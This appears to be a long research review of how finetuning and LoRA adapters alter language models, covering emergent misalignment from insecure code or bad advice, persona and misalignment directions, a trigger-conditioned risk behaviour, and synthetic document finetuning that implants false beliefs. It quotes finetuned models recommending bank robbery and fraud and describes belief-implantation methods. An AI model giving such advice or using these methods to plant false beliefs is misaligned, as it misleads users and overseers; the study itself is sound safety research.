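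Training might produce this without the model examining itself, by making everything connected with risk more probable. The model would then pick the gamble, say "risk" when choosing between two words, and give a high number when rating itself. A single fixed vector can produce much of the same behaviour, which fits this explanation. Even if the explanation is right, the change is more than style, because it is in a tendency that influences both choices and descriptions.

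The tendency also seems fairly specific. Bozoukov and colleagues trained the same Qwen model separately on risky choices and on insecure code, then used the direction from one task to steer the model on questions about the other. The risk directions produced the insecure-code self-description in only 18% to 22% of answers. The directions for the two tasks had cosine similarities near zero, which means they were nearly unrelated. So training a model to take financial risks did not make it generally ready to describe itself in bad or extreme terms.

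Some results are harder to explain as a simple pull towards one concept. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Plunkett and colleagues finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different attributes. In a choice between flats, the weights might set how much size counts compared with price. The models could then report their weights accurately without seeing their own choices. Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from general knowledge about how people choose.

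The earlier study *Looking Inward* (2024) found that a model could learn to predict its own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data could predict it. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. These results suggest that models can use some information about their own policy when they describe it, although a correct description doesn't show how the model obtained that information.

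### Harmful answers after training on insecure code

In another paper from 2025, Betley and colleagues showed that narrow training can have much broader effects. They finetuned models on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw, such as one that could let an attacker insert commands into a database query. Afterwards, the models sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

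Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence, a threshold meant to exclude nonsense. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered questions. The smaller figure probably better reflects how far the behaviour spreads, because questions chosen for a striking effect tend to overstate it.

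The clearest LoRA result in that work comes from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, trained with rank-32 adapters on all its linear layers. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, give its original rate of misaligned answers as 4.7%, compared with roughly 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-4.1. When they repeated the Qwen experiment, 6.6% of coherent answers were misaligned (95% confidence interval 4.3% to 10.1%). Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, trained the same model at many ranks and found a rate of around 2%, which varied with rank. Most of the effect came from two questions, one about making money quickly and one about a wish. Insecure code therefore has a real but small effect on this model, and the effect may depend heavily on a few questions.

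Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. Models finetuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and models finetuned on insecure code mostly did not either when the requests explained that the code was for a security course. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also describes both controls as free of the effect. The insecure answers were nearly identical with and without the explanation, so learning to write such code can't be the whole cause of the misalignment. The explanation changes what an example suggests about its author, because supplying flawed code for a lesson is helpful and hiding flaws from an unsuspecting user probably isn't.

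This suggests that the model infers from its training data what kind of author to imitate. A narrow set of bad examples could then change answers on many subjects, because that inference is relevant to all of them. The main alternative is that training changes some directions in the model that happen to be used for both the narrow task and unrelated behaviour, and the broad harm is a by-product.

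Nadaf's own results make the choice between these explanations less clear. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after finetuning on plain insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after finetuning on the educational version. The control therefore failed in this model, since the educational version produced, if anything, more misalignment. The first training step did shift probability towards misaligned answers slightly more for plain insecure code than for the educational version. But ordinary chat data shifted it at least as much as insecure code did, so this is weak support for the idea that the apparent intent behind the code is what matters.

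Other training data can produce a larger effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on correct or incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on incorrect advice in any of these subjects made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct advice did not. A version of GPT-4o without safety training also became misaligned, so the effect is not simply a loss of trained refusals. According to Drake and Eberstadt, these experiments used full finetuning and so do not show what a LoRA adapter can do.

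### A single adapter and a shared direction

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) made the effect easier to study with three sets of harmful advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports. They showed that a single rank-one adapter could produce it. Since such an adapter writes only one vector, the frozen model must supply most of the content of the harmful answers on different subjects. *An Emergent Mirage* repeated the experiment with the financial advice on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and misalignment rose sharply once training on the risky advice began.

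*An Emergent Mirage* also tested whether good examples could reverse the change. Training on 40 of them seemed to restore the model almost completely, and later training on bad advice then had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. They conclude that emergent misalignment is brittle and depends on surface features of the data. The length control is strong evidence against rapid recovery but weaker evidence against the original change, because the model still became misaligned with matched lengths.

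Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for a common internal cause in models finetuned on different harmful data. They computed the average activations over misaligned answers and over aligned answers, and subtracted one from the other:

v = mean(h over misaligned answers) − mean(h over aligned answers)

If v̂ is this vector scaled to length one, removing the direction from an activation h gives

h' = h − (v̂·h)v̂

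The new activation has no component along v̂ but is otherwise unchanged. A fall in misaligned behaviour after this ablation would show that the direction helps to cause that behaviour. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the directions Soligo and colleagues extracted from different models mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. A direction from one finetuned model could also suppress misalignment in another.

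In a separate experiment, Drake and Eberstadt took a model trained on openly harmful advice and removed that model's own direction. Its misalignment fell from 21% to 10%, so the direction accounts for a large part of the misalignment, but not all of it.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) traced the direction to particular attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of each layer. They trained three rank-32 adapters for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on each kind of bad advice. On 168 questions outside the training subjects, the models gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time after medical training, 34.5% after financial training and 27.3% after sports training.

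For each model, Haseeb and Tahir picked the five heads that did most to move activations along that model's misalignment direction. Three of the five were the same in all three models. They then replaced these five heads' outputs with the original model's while the finetuned model wrote its answers. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Training advice | Misaligned answers, finetuned model | Selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
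|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed at least as coherent, so the replacement did not reduce misalignment by breaking the model. The test used only nine questions, but five heads are a small share of the model's 576. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between the finetuned models. When Haseeb and Tahir transplanted the heads' outputs from one model into another, this restored on average between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect on the preference for misaligned answers. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* likewise found that different harmful datasets produce similar weight changes.

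However, the direction is not the same for every dataset. Li and colleagues finetuned Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on several datasets and found a cosine similarity of 0.77 between the medical and financial directions, but −0.04 between the medical and insecure-code directions. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model significantly increased misalignment. The format of the data may explain much of this difference. The medical, financial and sports datasets contain answers to people asking for advice, while the insecure-code dataset contains completed programs. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment after training fell by an average of 52.5%.

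Removing a direction during training can also increase misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the misalignment direction while fully finetuning it on bad medical advice, and its misalignment rate rose from about 24% to about 50%. So these harmful datasets don't all act through one direction that researchers can remove. There is good evidence for a shared direction across advice datasets in similar formats, and most of the LoRA results also come from such data.

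### Whether a new persona is only a new style

A defender of the style view can object that these models have only adopted a different persona, one they had already learned in pretraining. If finetuning on bad advice only makes a model talk like a villain, then emergent misalignment is a change in style.

There is good evidence that personas are involved. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after finetuning, and found a feature they called a toxic persona. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the finetuned versions. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models with public weights and found that finetuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering single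 features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models, and could return misaligned models almost to normal.

But a persona can include choices as well as a voice, and many of the changes in these experiments are in what the model chooses. In one example from the OpenAI study, a user needs money quickly and asks for ten ideas. The original GPT-4o starts with freelance work. After finetuning on incorrect car maintenance advice, the model suggests robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Both answers are numbered lists, and making them equally polite would not change what they recommend.

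Other questions in the same test ask about hangover cures, scuba diving without training, and what to do after an unplanned pregnancy when the father has disappeared. Here too, content matters more than tone. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical actions. A friendly answer that recommended fraud would meet this definition.

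After finetuning, the models in *An Emergent Mirage* sometimes gave harmful answers to harmless questions. But they showed no strong sign of misalignment on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse, so they had not simply become willing to do anything a user asked.

Haseeb and Tahir measured models' preferences between answers with fixed wording. For each question, they compared the average log-probability per token that a model gave to an aligned answer and a misaligned one. On ten held-out questions, all three finetuned models shifted towards the misaligned answer in nine cases, by an average of about 0.29 per token. If both answers are 50 tokens long, this multiplies the odds of the misaligned answer over the aligned one by e^(0.29 × 50), or about two million. The two answers could still differ in style, but the same finetuned model wrote both, so style is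 less likely to explain the shift than if different models had written them.

Nadaf tried to separate persona from style inside Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model processed the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as carefully cautious. The answers were identical, so the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf extracted a small set of persona directions from these differences, and a set of style directions from contrasts such as formal and casual speech. About 82% of the persona set lay outside the style set. The overlap was still far larger than chance would produce, so the model's representation of recklessness is partly, but not mostly, stylistic.

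Nadaf then removed the persona directions from the activations throughout finetuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. This evidence is weaker because the model also didn't learn to give the bad advice in its training data, so the intervention may have worked by preventing it from learning from that data at all. Adding the directions to the original model avoids this problem and produced misaligned answers in up to 45.4% of cases. All these results come from a single model.

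Li and colleagues argue that a change of persona is the wrong explanation. They gave finetuned models 822 questions and measured how far each question was from the training data in the original model's activations. The finetuned models tended to give less harmful answers to questions further from the training data. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models. Models prompted to play an evil character showed no such pattern. A complete switch of persona should affect distant questions about as much as close ones, so finetuning seems to have had a more limited effect.

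This result weakens the claim that narrow finetuning changes a model's whole character, but it also weakens the objection that finetuning changes only style. If the model had only learned to sound like a villain, there would be no obvious reason for it to do so less as questions became less similar to the training data. A learned tendency to give harmful advice, which generalizes most easily to similar questions, explains the pattern better.

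## The view that knowledge stays and its use changes

A model that suggests robbing a bank after finetuning on bad car advice can probably still explain that robbery is a crime. If so, finetuning has changed how the model uses that knowledge but not the knowledge itself. A third group of researchers expects that finetuning usually leaves most of a model's representations in place and changes which of them drive its answers. They accept the superficial alignment hypothesis's claim that knowledge comes from pretraining, but they think finetuning can change decisions as well as format.

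### Early evidence from simple skills

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small models to count letters in strings, then finetuned them to count the letter *b*. In some of the finetuning data, *b* always occurred exactly once more than *a*, so a model that could already count *a* could get the right answer by adding one. Models that had rarely counted *b* in pretraining seem to have learned something like this. Their accuracy at counting *a* collapsed, but if the finetuning had used a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored it. Jain and colleagues call such a small change on top of an intact skill a wrapper.

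They also finetuned small story-writing models to stop including plot twists. In one version, 30 steps of retraining on stories with twists raised the share of generated stories with a twist from 44% to 81%. A model pretrained on stories without twists went from 12% to 31% in the same number of steps. None of these experiments used LoRA.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full finetuning. They told models which objects were in which of seven boxes, then asked what one box contained. Meta's Llama-7B got 66% right. Two versions finetuned on arithmetic, one with LoRA and one with full finetuning, both got 82%. In the original model, 72 attention heads were enough for the task. When the researchers disabled all the other heads, the same 72 gave 73% in the LoRA version and 72% in the fully finetuned one. The finetuned models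 also used extra heads, about 175 in total, but these had the same functions. Some of the heads fetch the object's name. Copying their outputs from a finetuned model into the original raised the original's accuracy to that of the finetuned model.

This evidence comes from one task, and finetuning could keep the same heads but make larger changes to how they work together. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) found that the components involved in a task changed little during finetuning, while the connections between them changed significantly.

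### Information that the answers do not reflect

These early studies looked at skills that finetuning improved or suppressed. Laubrock asked whether a model's answers reflect what it represents, and how post-training affects this. He compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion weights with the post-trained versions that their developers released. The main task was to judge whether a human or an AI wrote a German text. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. For each text, Laubrock measured how much more probable "AI" was than "human" as the model's answer. He also trained linear probes to make the same judgment from the model's activations.

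He scored both with d' (d-prime), a measure of sensitivity from psychology. Suppose there are five AI texts and five human texts, which make 25 pairs of one AI text and one human text. If the AI text gets the higher "AI" score in 19 of the pairs, the proportion of correctly ordered pairs, called the AUC, is 0.76. Then

d' = √2 × z(AUC)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Here z(0.76) is about 0.71, so d' is about 1. If the model orders half the pairs correctly, d' is 0, and if it orders only 10 of 25 correctly, d' is about −0.36. A general leaning towards "human" lowers every score equally and leaves the order unchanged, so it can't make d' negative. A clearly negative d' means that features typical of AI texts push the model towards "human".

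The probes separated the two kinds of text well, with a median d' of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did at least as well on the chats, so ordinary vocabulary carried much of the distinguishing information there. The models' own answers were often near chance or worse. After post-training, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored −1.01 on the newspaper segments.

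Post-training lowered d' in 14 of 18 comparisons between a base model and its final version, and by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). A fall of this size would take a model from putting 50% of pairs in the right order, which is chance, to about 40%. On the textbook summaries, d' for the largest model, Gemma 3 12B, fell from 1.64 to 0.68, or from about 88% of pairs in the right order to about 68%. The average fall was similar across three wordings of the prompt, but individual comparisons varied a good deal, and only 8 of the 18 showed a fall with all three.

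The fall also mostly reflects a change in the models' preferences, and their verdicts changed less. In 23 of 36 tests, the model gave the same verdict on more than 95% of the texts, so reordering its preferences could hardly change what a user would read.

Post-training also made the models respond much more strongly to information in the prompt. Laubrock told them in some prompts that 20% of the texts came from an AI, and in others that 80% did. By Bayes' rule, going from 20% to 80% should raise the log-odds of "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. The base models' log-odds rose by only 0.18 to 1.40 on average, while five of the six post-trained models overreacted, with increases of 3.67 to 10.93. Part of the overreaction occurred because the post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds in general, and its size depended on the wording.

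### When post-training repairs the answers

On another task, post-training often improved the answers. Laubrock gave the models statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" and asked whether they were true. Probes separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly in every base model. But in their answers, the base versions of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B had a d' of only 0.80 and −0.88. After supervised finetuning, OLMo reached 3.36 and Apertus reached 4.54, the highest value this test could give.

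The base models may have responded to whether the city and country belonged together and ignored the "not", as a probe trained on plain statements did when Laubrock applied it to the negated ones. Two other base models, Qwen3-8B and OLMo 3, already classified the negated statements perfectly. Post-training left Qwen3-8B's performance unchanged and made OLMo 3's slightly worse. On statements about miscellaneous facts, the base models' answers were mostly already close to what the probes could detect, and post-training changed them much less.

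So post-training helped most where the model represented the relevant information but didn't use it correctly. The negation result is also easier for others to check than the authorship result, because the statements are public, whereas Laubrock cannot share the authorship texts.

### Where in the model the answers change

Probes trained on a base model's activations for an authorship text also worked on the post-trained model, losing an average of at most 0.15 in d' at any depth. At the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms, the average loss in the upper layers was 0.7 to 1.9. This suggests that the text's representation stayed much the same while its readout changed. However, many of the probes on the text were already at their maximum score, which could hide a moderate loss, and a probe can't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

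Laubrock therefore also used model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another and passes the activations across unchanged. This can work because both versions developed from the same pretrained weights. If post-training only changed the final step before the answer, the upper layers should determine how well the combined model performs.

In Apertus, the decline on the textbook summaries after supervised finetuning came from the first 8 of the model's 32 layers. The base version scored 0.43 and the finetuned version scored −0.04. A model combining the base version's first 8 layers with the finetuned version's remaining layers scored 0.59, while the reverse combination scored −0.50. In OLMo 2, the first 6 finetuned layers were enough to produce the full decline. For the negated statements, the middle layers, roughly 9 to 16, mattered most.

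Two of these Apertus hybrids scored outside the range of the models they came from, so stitching has effects of its own. Its results were also less consistent on the short chats. They are fairly good evidence that the relevant weight changes aren't confined to the last layers, but they don't show exactly where the model goes wrong.

A layer applies the same weights at every position in the prompt, so Laubrock patched activations from one version into the other at selected positions to find out which positions mattered. In the default authorship prompt, the question comes after the text. At layer 16, patching the finetuned version's activations for the text into the base version of Apertus left its d' at 0.43. Patching in the activations for the positions after the text lowered d' to −0.42, and the reverse swap raised the finetuned version's d' from −0.04 to 0.41. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.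 Changes to early weights can therefore alter how the model processes the question while having little effect on how it processes the text.

This separation is less clear in the lower layers. In Apertus, the activations for the text carried a substantial part of the difference up to about layer 12, but in OLMo 2 they carried none. For negated statements, OLMo 2 was the stronger exception. Giving the base version the finetuned version's layer 12 activations for the statement produced 82% of the improvement. This also held when the question came after the statement, so finetuning must have changed how the model encoded the negated statement itself. In three other models, the statement's activations transferred at most 19% to 45% of the improvement, depending on the model.

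These results support a moderate version of the view, since post-training mostly changed the readout but sometimes also changed the representation. The models' developers did this post-training, and for OLMo 2 it updated all the weights, so the results don't show what a LoRA adapter does.

### Two thousand examples and an adapter

Training data might explain why post-training helped with negation and hurt with authorship. Laubrock searched the 939,344 conversations used for OLMo 2's supervised finetuning and found 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true or false, but none to judge whether a text came from an AI. This fits the idea that post-training improves how a model uses its knowledge when the data contain good examples of the judgment, but the evidence is only correlational.

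He then tested the idea by training rank-16 LoRA adapters on all the attention and MLP matrices of the OLMo 2 base model. He trained every adapter on the same 20,000 ordinary conversations. For some, he added 1,994 authorship judgments of German news texts, with either correct or random labels. For others, he added the same texts with a question about their topic instead of their authorship. The table gives the average d' of the models' answers over three training runs.

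| Test texts | Conversations only | Correct labels added | Random labels added | Topic question added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New news texts | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Short chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Training on about 2,000 correct labels greatly improved the answers on three kinds of text, including newspaper segments and textbook summaries by AI models that had written none of the training texts. Training on random labels or on the topic question had no such effect, so practice with the format can't explain the improvement. On the chats, however, training on the correct labels made the answers worse than chance.

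The base model's own activations help explain this failure. A probe that Laubrock trained on news texts in the base model ranked the chats in the wrong order, with a d' of −0.44, because the cues that mark AI news texts don't mark AI chat messages. After training with correct labels, the models' answers to individual chats had a rank correlation of 0.68 with this probe's scores, against 0.04 after training with random labels. The answers correlated less well, at 0.32, with the scores of a classifier based on word frequencies in the same news texts. The adapters had apparently connected the answer to a signal that the base model already represented, even for texts where the signal was misleading.

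The models trained with correct labels still contained the information needed for the chats. A new probe trained on the chats scored 1.32 in these models and 1.42 in the base model, while the trained models' own answers scored −0.58.

This is the study's most direct evidence about LoRA, though it comes from one base model and one rank. It shows that a LoRA adapter can set the direction of a readout. But the adapters trained only on conversations didn't reproduce the decline that followed OLMo 2's official finetuning, so that decline may have had a different cause.

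### Adapters that mostly add one direction

An adapter may often need to do little more than push activations in one direction. The risk-seeking adapter from *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* worked this way, and a single trained vector could replace it. Wang and colleagues also trained models on distances from an unnamed "City 12345" to known cities, or on the inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless codename, then tested whether the models could identify the city or describe the function. Adapters in one well-chosen layer usually did at least as well as adapters in every layer, and the vectors they added were again nearly parallel.

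Wang and colleagues also replaced the adapter with the average of the vectors it added. In early layers, this worked about as well as the adapter on the function task, though less reliably. When they translated the direction from a safety-trained adapter into vocabulary, the closest words included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages. They suggest that the original model already represents such concepts and uses them in many later computations, so adding one vector can change both its choices and how it describes itself. But the city directions didn't translate into meaningful words.

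*Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding a fixed vector v to a layer's output is equivalent to adding v to the layer's bias, a constant added to the output for every input. An adapter has no bias, so to imitate one it presumably has to detect something present in almost every activation.

Attention can make a fixed vector act conditionally, as in the task with the risk trigger. At the last token, an attention head multiplies the activation h by a matrix W_Q to get a query. It compares this query with a key k_j for each earlier token j. Ignoring normalisation, adding v to h changes the score of token j to

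(W_Q(h + v))·k_j = (W_Q h)·k_j + (W_Q v)·k_j

The vector v is the same in every prompt, but the last term depends on which tokens the prompt contains. Suppose 100 earlier tokens have equal scores, so each gets 1% of the head's attention. If the last term is 5 for the trigger and 0 for every other token, the trigger's share rises to e⁵/(e⁵ + 99), or about 60%. The head then copies much more information from the trigger to the last token. If that information favours the risky option, the model chooses it. In a prompt without the trigger, no score rises and the head behaves as before.

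Wang and colleagues call their evidence for this mechanism preliminary, and there are several reasons not to extend the constant-vector account to all adapters. The trigger-trained models behaved correctly on new examples of the same kind, but they were worse than the original model at reporting that they had a trigger. In the city and function tasks, the researchers added the trained vector only at the codename, so they supplied the condition themselves. Their similarity measure ignored sign and length, so an adapter could have a much stronger effect on some texts than on others and still appear to use one direction. Repeated training runs on the same function produced quite different vectors, so a concept may not have a unique direction.

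How strongly each part of an adapter acts depends on the input, which is why *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes LoRA as conditional steering. When that strength hardly varies, the part adds a nearly constant vector. *First-Order Steering* (2026) derives fixed vectors from adapters by averaging an approximation of their effect over many activations, which discards whatever depends on the input.

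How much this loses seems to depend on what the adapter has to learn. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) compared steering vectors with adapters of the same size in models that generate images and video. The adapters had no detectable advantage in reproducing the gains from reinforcement learning in three models, and did worse in a fourth. But when the task was drawing a fictional person the model had never seen, the vectors recovered only 68% to 83% of the gain from ordinary adapters, and adapters of the same size as the vectors recovered more. We would expect this if a constant vector can call up something the model already represents but is less able to add something new. Language models may differ from image models here.

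Full finetuning can also teach a model a single direction, though apparently less strongly than LoRA. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers steered a teacher model towards a trait and trained a student on the teacher's number sequences. With rank-8 adapters, the change in the student's activations had a similarity above 0.5 to the teacher's steering vector for every trait. With full finetuning, the similarity was above 0.3, and the student's behaviour shifted less. However, *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that steering and weight changes can each express functions that the other cannot, and that training both together can outperform training either alone.

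### The same representation with a different policy

The coin toss shows how a change of readout can become a change of policy. A toss that pays 120 euros or nothing has an average payoff of 60 euros and a standard deviation, a measure of its risk, of 60 euros. Suppose a model represents both numbers correctly and compares the toss with a sure 50 euros using the rule

log-odds of the toss = 0.1 × (60 − 50) − c × 60

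where c is the weight the model gives to risk. If c is 0.05, the log-odds are −2 and the model takes the toss 12% of the time. If finetuning lowers c to 0.01, they rise to 0.4 and the model takes it 60% of the time. A probe on the description of the toss would read an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 60 in both cases. But because c applies to every gamble, the model would now accept many other risks that it used to refuse, and it could do so in exactly the same tone.

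Laubrock's adapters are a real example of this, although they changed judgments about texts rather than choices between gambles. Probes on the texts transferred between the base model and the finetuned models with almost no loss, even where the answers changed greatly. Evidence that a finetuned model represents a situation as it did before is therefore not enough to show that only its style has changed.

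## Whether implanted beliefs are held or only recited

Most cake recipes use an oven temperature of about 350°F (177°C). Suppose an adapter makes a model answer 450°F (232°C) when asked for this temperature. If the model still writes 350°F into a recipe, or takes the claim back as soon as someone objects, it has only learned to recite a sentence. It has acquired something closer to a belief if it plans, calculates and argues on the basis of 450°F.

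Hua's doubt about what it means for a language model to believe something applies here too. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) works around it by measuring belief depth, the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. Its tests cover generality (whether the model uses the claim in related tasks), robustness (whether the claim survives doubt and argument) and internal representation (whether the activations look like those for true statements). A model could pass all three without believing anything in the human sense, but it would treat the implanted oven temperature much as it treats the boiling point of water.

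### Documents from a world where the claim is true

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) starts with a few paragraphs describing a world where the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences. In the cake world, professional bakers also use frozen butter and add olive oil and vinegar to the batter. A language model proposes kinds of document that might exist in this world, such as news articles and textbooks, then writes and revises thousands of these documents. For each claim, Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens, for roughly $80.

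They then trained rank-64 LoRA adapters for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to predict these documents, as in pretraining. The documents were not conversations, so the model had no example answers to copy. The training data also included 40,000 ordinary web pages, and each synthetic document began with a marker that the model didn't have to predict. Without these precautions, the models often brought up the implanted subject in unrelated conversations. Such narrow training also leaves traces in the model's activations on unrelated text. Rank-one adapters implanted the claims much less well after one pass through the documents, but did well after ten.

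To implant a belief, the documents had to agree with the description of the false world and state the claim directly. Whether they cited famous experts, invented experts or nobody made no difference. Belief usually appeared with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and the least plausible claims needed the most documents.

### Four classes of claim and three ways to implant them

Slocum and colleagues tested 24 false claims, sorted by how strongly the model's existing knowledge contradicts them. Nine were classed as egregious, and the other three classes had five each.

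| Class | Example | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts the claim |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts the claim on inspection |
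| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

The cake claim is a hard case because it is in the egregious class. The probability the original model assigned to the false answer in multiple-choice questions was a good predictor of whether SDF would work, with an r² of nearly 0.6 on most measures.

For comparison, the researchers also tried to implant the claims by prompting and by mechanistic editing. For prompting, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) for each claim, and the researchers used the most effective one. For mechanistic editing, they used AlphaEdit, which looks for the layer where a fact seems to be stored and calculates a weight change that links the subject to a new answer, such as 450°F instead of 350°F. Each edit handles only a short statement, so they had to split each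 false world into many single-sentence edits.

### Using the claim in other tasks

A model that has only memorised a sentence about cakes should do badly when a task never asks for the baking temperature. Slocum and colleagues used three kinds of task to check this:

- In downstream tasks, the model had to do a job for which the claim mattered, such as writing code for a smart oven or a web page with a recipe.
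- Questions about causal implications asked about a consequence of the claim without mentioning it, such as the safety rules a commercial bakery needs for hot equipment.
- Fermi estimates are rough calculations from a chain of assumptions. Here, the model might estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how long ovens last and so on how hot they run.

A belief about baking temperature could affect a Fermi estimate of how many ovens a chain replaces each year. A chain with 100 ovens that each last ten years would replace 10 a year, or 12.5 if baking at 450°F shortened their life to eight years. A model would reach the higher figure only if it connected the temperature to oven wear.

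Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the true or the false version of the world, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers. Both prompted and SDF models used most of the implanted claims in all three kinds of task, though they used egregious claims much less in the downstream tasks. The mechanistically edited models mostly failed to use the implanted claims. SDF had to generalise further than prompting, because its training documents looked nothing like these tasks. The documents were all in English, but the SDF models gave answers in line with the claims just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

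The variety of the documents mattered a great deal. When Slocum and colleagues replaced them with 40,000 paraphrases of the description of the false world, the models did about as well on direct questions but clearly worse on tasks that required them to use the claim. So training can teach a model to recite a claim without getting it to apply the claim widely, and a test of only direct questions would not reveal the difference.

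The generality scores may still overstate how much the models reason with a claim. For Fermi estimates, the judge was told to count an answer as belief only if it contained specific details from the false world, so a model could score well by mentioning those details even if they didn't affect its calculation. In one example, an SDF model had learned that traders unconsciously prefer prices in Fibonacci ratios. It was asked to estimate how much universities in the northeastern United States earn from graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. It cited brain scans and a hedge fund from its training documents and arrived at $66 million. The prompted model estimated $23 million, and the edited one $23.4 million. The false belief may have raised the SDF model's estimate, but single answers to such a vague question could easily differ this much anyway.

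### Holding the claim under challenge

Prompting and SDF gave similar results on generality but very different ones on robustness. To test robustness, Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In other tests, they showed the models a text containing the implanted claim and asked what was wrong with the text, or had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. The prompted models often gave up the claim, while the SDF models mostly kept it unless it was egregious.

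One of the false claims was that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022, by 52% to 48%. After the warning about false finetuning, the prompted model correctly reported that the amendment had failed, while the SDF model repeated that it had passed with 52%. By the end of the debate, the prompted model had conceded that its account was "problematic", while the SDF model was still explaining how rural turnout had decided the vote. However, Claude mostly attacked the story's coherence in these debates, and a user who knew the real result would probably have made a stronger case.

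Evidence from outside the conversation had a larger effect. SDF models gave up their implanted claims much more often when a simulated web search returned a detailed description of the true world. But the original model moved towards the false claim by a similar amount for most classes when the search returned the false description. Implanted and genuine knowledge seem about equally easy to override, so this isn't good evidence that the implanted beliefs are shallow.

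Belief in the egregious claims was more fragile. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. When the researchers presented the true and false worlds side by side and asked which was more likely, neither SDF nor prompting produced high rates of belief in egregious claims. So a model can rely on a false claim in its work and still have the knowledge to reject it. This is close to the view that finetuning changes how a model uses its knowledge but leaves the knowledge in place, at least for claims that contradict much of what the model learned in pretraining.

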